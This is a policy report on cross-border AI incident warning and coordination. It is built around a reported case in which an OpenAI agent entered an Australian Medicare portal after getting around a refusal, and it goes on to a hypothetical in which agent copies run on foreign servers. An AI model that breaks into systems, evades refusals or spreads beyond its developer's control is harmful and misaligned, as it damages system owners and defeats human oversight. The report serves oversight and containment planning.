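| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, tell the signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
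| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the incident | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took at least 29 more days to tell Australia. The Australian government took another nine days to pass the warning to the prime minister's office.

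OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. to an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. A call to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which runs a 24-hour cyber hotline, might have saved several days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also said investigators would ask why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

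OpenAI probably had no legal duty to warn Australia. The country had no law specifically on AI incidents, although the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Australia's privacy law requires notice of serious breaches of personal information, which this incident apparently did not involve. Officials told the minister responsible for Services Australia that the breach had no regulatory implications.

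Services Australia could verify part of the report by itself. Its testers confirmed the weakness, and its logs helped show what the agent had done. But only OpenAI could know what instructions the agent had received and whether other agents had behaved the same way elsewhere. ASD contacted OpenAI's Australian staff on 16 September. The next day, ASD helped schedule a call for five days later with the company's security team in San Francisco.

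Nobody had the specific job of warning other countries. ASD has foreign counterparts, and Australia's AI Safety Institute belongs to the AI network. But the institute heard nothing until nine days after OpenAI's email. That afternoon, one of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had told it, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The head of cybersecurity at Services Australia replied that his team had concentrated on handling the breach as a cyber incident.

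His team had rated the incident "low" in impact. That was reasonable by the usual cybersecurity standards, which measure harm to data and services. An AI institute would also want to know that an agent had met a refusal and found a way around it, because another agent built on the same model might do the same on a more important system. Information Age reports that OpenAI had disclosed six other security incidents overseas by 18 September. Only OpenAI could then compare them all.

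### Laws that require a report

The EU and two US states require developers to report some AI incidents. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the EU had just postponed most of its rules for those systems to December 2027 or later, so the article may have little effect until then. A separate reporting duty covers the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines for those reports.

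| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Would it have covered the Medicare case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duty on the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 5 days for a serious cyber breach and 2 for severe disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not, because the harm was too small |
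| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Probably not, because nobody was hurt |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state | 72 hours | Not in force |

If the incident had qualified under all three rules and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, its report would have been due on 15 August in New York, 17 August under the EU code and 27 August in California. OpenAI wrote to Australia on 10 September, two weeks after the last of these dates.

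Even a report filed on time would have gone to an office in Brussels, Albany or Sacramento. None of these laws requires the developer to notify the country whose computers its agent has entered. A state emergency office in California might pass the information to the federal government, but that office has little experience warning foreign ministries.

Another gap, according to Mengesha and colleagues, is that each law is written as if whoever receives a report can work out who or what caused the incident, contain it and repair the damage. An office that can only file the report meets its legal duty but doesn't make anyone safer.

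### A line between Washington and Beijing

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced on 25 September 2026 a channel with China for AI incidents, along with regular talks that it calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. The next exchange was due by November.

A direct line between the US and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent got loose in a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government, and a prompt call could help explain what had happened. But a channel does not oblige either side to send a message or answer one. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. The channel also would not help countries such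 as Australia that get caught up in an incident involving an American or Chinese company.

Warnings and coordination could also come through the G7. In June 2026 its leaders met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Cohere, a Canadian developer. Cohere's Aidan Gomez described a consensus on finding a way to "align standards between the democracies" (Hemmadi, 2026, *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards*). G7 ministers continued the discussions in October. The group has no permanent secretariat and no authority over its members, and its presidency passes from France to the United States in 2027. Whether it develops a common way to handle incidents will therefore depend heavily on the American government, which dislikes international rules for AI.

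### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron convened about fifty political leaders, company executives, researchers and others on 9 November 2026, some by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Its first state signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Four civil society organisations also signed, as did ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

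ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments. Signatories promised to:

- build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, using the AI network's work
- publish the results that are not sensitive in a standard form and collect them in one public repository
- strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible loss of control
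- study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation

Developers also agreed to disclose known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems, and to build ways to interrupt those systems. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

These promises address several of the weaknesses in the Medicare case, and OpenAI has signed them. But the announced commitments include no deadline for a warning and do not specify which office should receive it. The Élysée's communiqué contained no timetable for carrying out the commitments and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The Paris Call is only a declaration, whereas the companies that promised WHO a share of their pandemic flu vaccines signed enforceable contracts.

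Its membership is also incomplete. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended the meeting without signing. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways.

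Two weeks later, Macron said the signatories had grown to 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of AI companies, and argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to get access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. That condition would give the Call some force, much as trade restrictions helped the Montreal Protocol. Signatory countries would have to write it into their own laws, and a country with a small market that did so alone might lose the companies' services.

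### Proposals for a standing body

Scientists from China and Western countries had proposed a more ambitious system in September 2024, at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Venice. National AI safety authorities would agree on how to register powerful models, report incidents and respond when a model crossed a "tripwire", a sign of danger defined in advance. An international body would bring the authorities together and make sure states adopted a minimum set of precautions. Later it could check compliance, with penalties such as loss of market access.

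The Venice proposal starts as an advisory network and could become a binding regime. The advisory network seems achievable, since existing institutes would mostly need to agree on definitions and procedures. A binding regime would require states to let others check what their companies are doing, and no major AI power has accepted that.

Chatham House, a London think tank, argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) for AI institutes with crisis mandates. It found that governments built their response networks for the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19 during those emergencies instead of beforehand. Under a crisis mandate, an institute would have staff on duty at night who were allowed to share what they know, and other departments would have to report incidents to it at once. Services Australia might then have called Australia's institute on the first day.

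Institutes such as Britain's depend on developers' goodwill, and companies might share less with an organisation that could help shut them down. One solution is for the institute to investigate and advise while a different authority gives any orders, as happens with air accidents. Under International Civil Aviation Organization rules, the country where an aircraft crashes investigates, and the country where it was designed has a right to take part. The purpose of the investigation is to prevent another crash, and courts or regulators deal with blame separately.

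In October 2026 a letter from scientists called for an international body to set standards for containment and keep records of incidents. Containment means keeping an AI system within the computers and permissions its developer intended. In the Medicare case, a common record would have let officials compare the breach with OpenAI's other incidents without relying on the company to do it. The record would have to give the type of system, what it did, how people noticed and whether the correction worked, but it need not name every victim.

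UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the latest proposal on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados. He wants governments to develop a common framework within a year that would include independent checks of advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents. In *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, Berliner Zeitung described the hosts' closing declaration as a political appeal and found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to it. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it.

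### Secrecy, rivalry and too many bodies

Developers may worry that a report will reveal trade secrets or show attackers a weakness, and governments may worry that it will expose their intelligence sources. An early warning needs little of this information. It should tell other countries which system is involved, what to look for and how to protect themselves. The traffic light labels used by the response teams could limit who sees the rest.

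Officials can also want secrecy because they fear bad publicity. On 18 September the cybersecurity chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. That was sensible while his staff were still checking what the agent had done. But a network should put a time limit on such agreements, or one embarrassed member could keep a warning from the others.

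Rivalry between governments is harder to deal with. At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, the leader of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026). A government might hide an incident that made its leading company look careless, or suspect that a rival's warning was a trick. Rival powers do cooperate on asteroids, but any country with a good telescope can check an asteroid's orbit, whereas only an AI agent's developer, or an authority that can compel the developer, can see the full record of what the agent did. A network of rivals could still share facts that victims can confirm for themselves, such as which systems an agent had entered.

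Another body might also add to the confusion. Homeland Security Newswire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes frameworks, summits and laws that have narrow scope, exclude countries or lack enforcement, and considers whether the UN could coordinate them. In the Medicare case, existing cyber staff took the portal offline 34 minutes after informing ASD, and an AI body probably could not have done that faster. It could have helped by asking whether similar agents had got into systems in other countries. AI institutes would therefore do better to join the contact lists that cyber response teams already use than to build their own.

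Critics also argue that rules would be premature, because experts don't yet agree on what counts as a serious AI incident. That is a good reason not to fix permanent limits on models too early, but reporting shouldn't wait, since officials need reports to find out which definitions work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, said after the Delhi summit that governments should use its voluntary commitments as a basis for binding ones. The Rotterdam Convention on chemicals also grew out of voluntary arrangements.

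### What governments would need to be able to do

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a way to plan for AI crises without predicting which is most likely. Relying on such predictions can leave a government prepared for the wrong crisis, as when Britain prepared for pandemic flu and then faced COVID-19. The team imagined many different crises and looked for government capabilities that would help in a large number of them.

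The team built its scenarios from four classes of threat: loss of control over an AI system, dangerous concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class, it varied three features. Cyber scenarios, for example, differed in whether someone intended the harm, whether few or many people had access to the AI system, and whether the system acted without human approval. Each feature had two options, which gives eight combinations per class and 32 in all. The final library contained 28 scenarios.

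They defined a capability as an action that a government can take on a particular target, such as containing the deployment of a model. For each scenario, they decided:

- whether the capability would be relevant
- whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation
- whether the response would fail without it
- how much it would help, on a scale of one to three
- how much its side effects would cost, on the same scale

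A planner can then apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under a cautious rule, the planner counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least moderately without causing the worst side effects. Under a stricter rule, the planner counts only those in which the capability could change the course of the crisis.

Joint international action and mobilising institutions ranked near the top under nearly every rule. This supports the case for an advisory network, since both depend on knowing whom to call. But coordination, though useful in many crises, was seldom enough to stop one. Under the stricter rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model's deployment, which ranked first.

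Governments would need to prepare nearly all the capabilities the team rated, because they could not improvise them in time. Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. In some, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no realistic substitute, so a government missing any one of those 12 might fail. Biological and cyber crises looked somewhat easier, because health agencies and cyber teams already exist.

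These results are provisional, as the researchers stress. They listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, with at most two ratings each. They assigned the ratings themselves instead of asking a large panel of experts. Joint international action might fall in the ranking once someone rates the other 52. The study also does not specify when a government should act, so it cannot supply the triggers an AI network would need.

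Its practical advice is better supported than the numbers. It recommends that governments name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and check whether their contacts with developers, suppliers and foreign regulators still work. Both steps cost little, and the Medicare case is an independent reason to take them.

### Few signs of practice

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators. It found low readiness for AI emergencies and for cross-border exercises. Most countries had done better at creating institutions than at testing systems or checking compliance.

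The assessment grouped information exchange and exercises together, so a country with a low score may still have taken part in exercises. It also relied on public documents, so a government that rehearses in secret would get no credit. The study's writers came mainly from Chinese institutions, although a Cambridge researcher co-led the programme. They presented the sample as a basis for analysis, not a ranking.

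Some governments have practised for parts of an AI emergency. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in 2024, and in January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information about such incidents. The exercises and the guide concentrated on cybersecurity, so they offer less help with an AI agent that its developer can't control.

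The AI network could start with a drill in which each of its ten members receives a fictional report from a developer at night, then has to identify the national authority with power to act and warn the other nine members. Members could publish how long this took without revealing anything sensitive. In Australia, such a drill might have shown that a report could sit unread in a public inbox for a day and a half. A harder exercise could use the scenarios from the August study, which are easy to share with allies because they contain no secret intelligence.

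### The first 24 hours

Suppose that on a Friday evening a developer in country A discovers that one of its AI agents has broken into hospital computers in countries B and C. Copies of the agent are running on rented servers in country D. The developer also sells the underlying model to customers in 30 countries. The governments of A, B, C and D all belong to an advisory network whose contact points answer at night.

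| Hours | What an advisory network could do | What needs national legal power |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Receive the developer's report, record the time and alert every contact point | Requiring a reluctant developer to report |
| 2–6 | Send hospitals' response teams a list of signs to look for, and ask institutes to test the model | Seizing records from the hosting company in D |
| 6–12 | Compare the test results and tell governments how certain they are | Ordering the hosting company to stop the copies |
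| 12–18 | Call officials together and set out the options, including the harm a shutdown might do | Ordering the developer to suspend its service |
| 18–24 | Publish advice, correct false reports and announce the time of the next update | Extending or lifting the orders, and opening an investigation |

The developer can act faster than any government because it can stop the agents on its own machines and suspend the service without waiting for an order. Signatories of the Paris Call have promised to prepare for this. Governments need legal powers if the developer hesitates or if, as here, copies are running on someone else's computers.

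By the sixth hour, testers in A and B have reproduced the agent's behaviour and testers in C have not. The network should issue its warning without waiting for them to agree. It can report that two of three teams reproduced the behaviour, explain how their methods differed and say when it expects to know more. Hospitals can look for intruders in the meantime, which does little harm if the alarm is false.

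Suspending the service is a harder decision. If 200 other hospitals use the model to schedule operations, a sudden shutdown could put more patients at risk than the agent has. The network's members can find out which essential services depend on the model and how long they could manage without it. Ministers or regulators must then decide, because they, unlike a network of experts, are answerable for the consequences.

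Their powers vary. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but the AI Act's procedures were not written for urgent action outside working hours. Australia's critical infrastructure law lets the government, as a last resort, direct operators of important systems during a serious cyber incident. Neither the Commission nor the Australian government could order a hosting company in country D to switch off its servers. If D has no emergency law, officials there may need a court order, and a written finding from several foreign institutes could help them get one.

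A government can also get some of this power by contract. At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that being able to switch off an AI product should be a condition of buying it. Such a clause would protect her government's systems, but it would not affect the copies in country D.

Country D may not have anyone to switch off the servers. Gill cited World Bank figures showing about 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. If D has no team, the network could find foreign specialists to help, just as WHO's outbreak network finds epidemiologists. The specialists would still need the government's permission to touch the servers.
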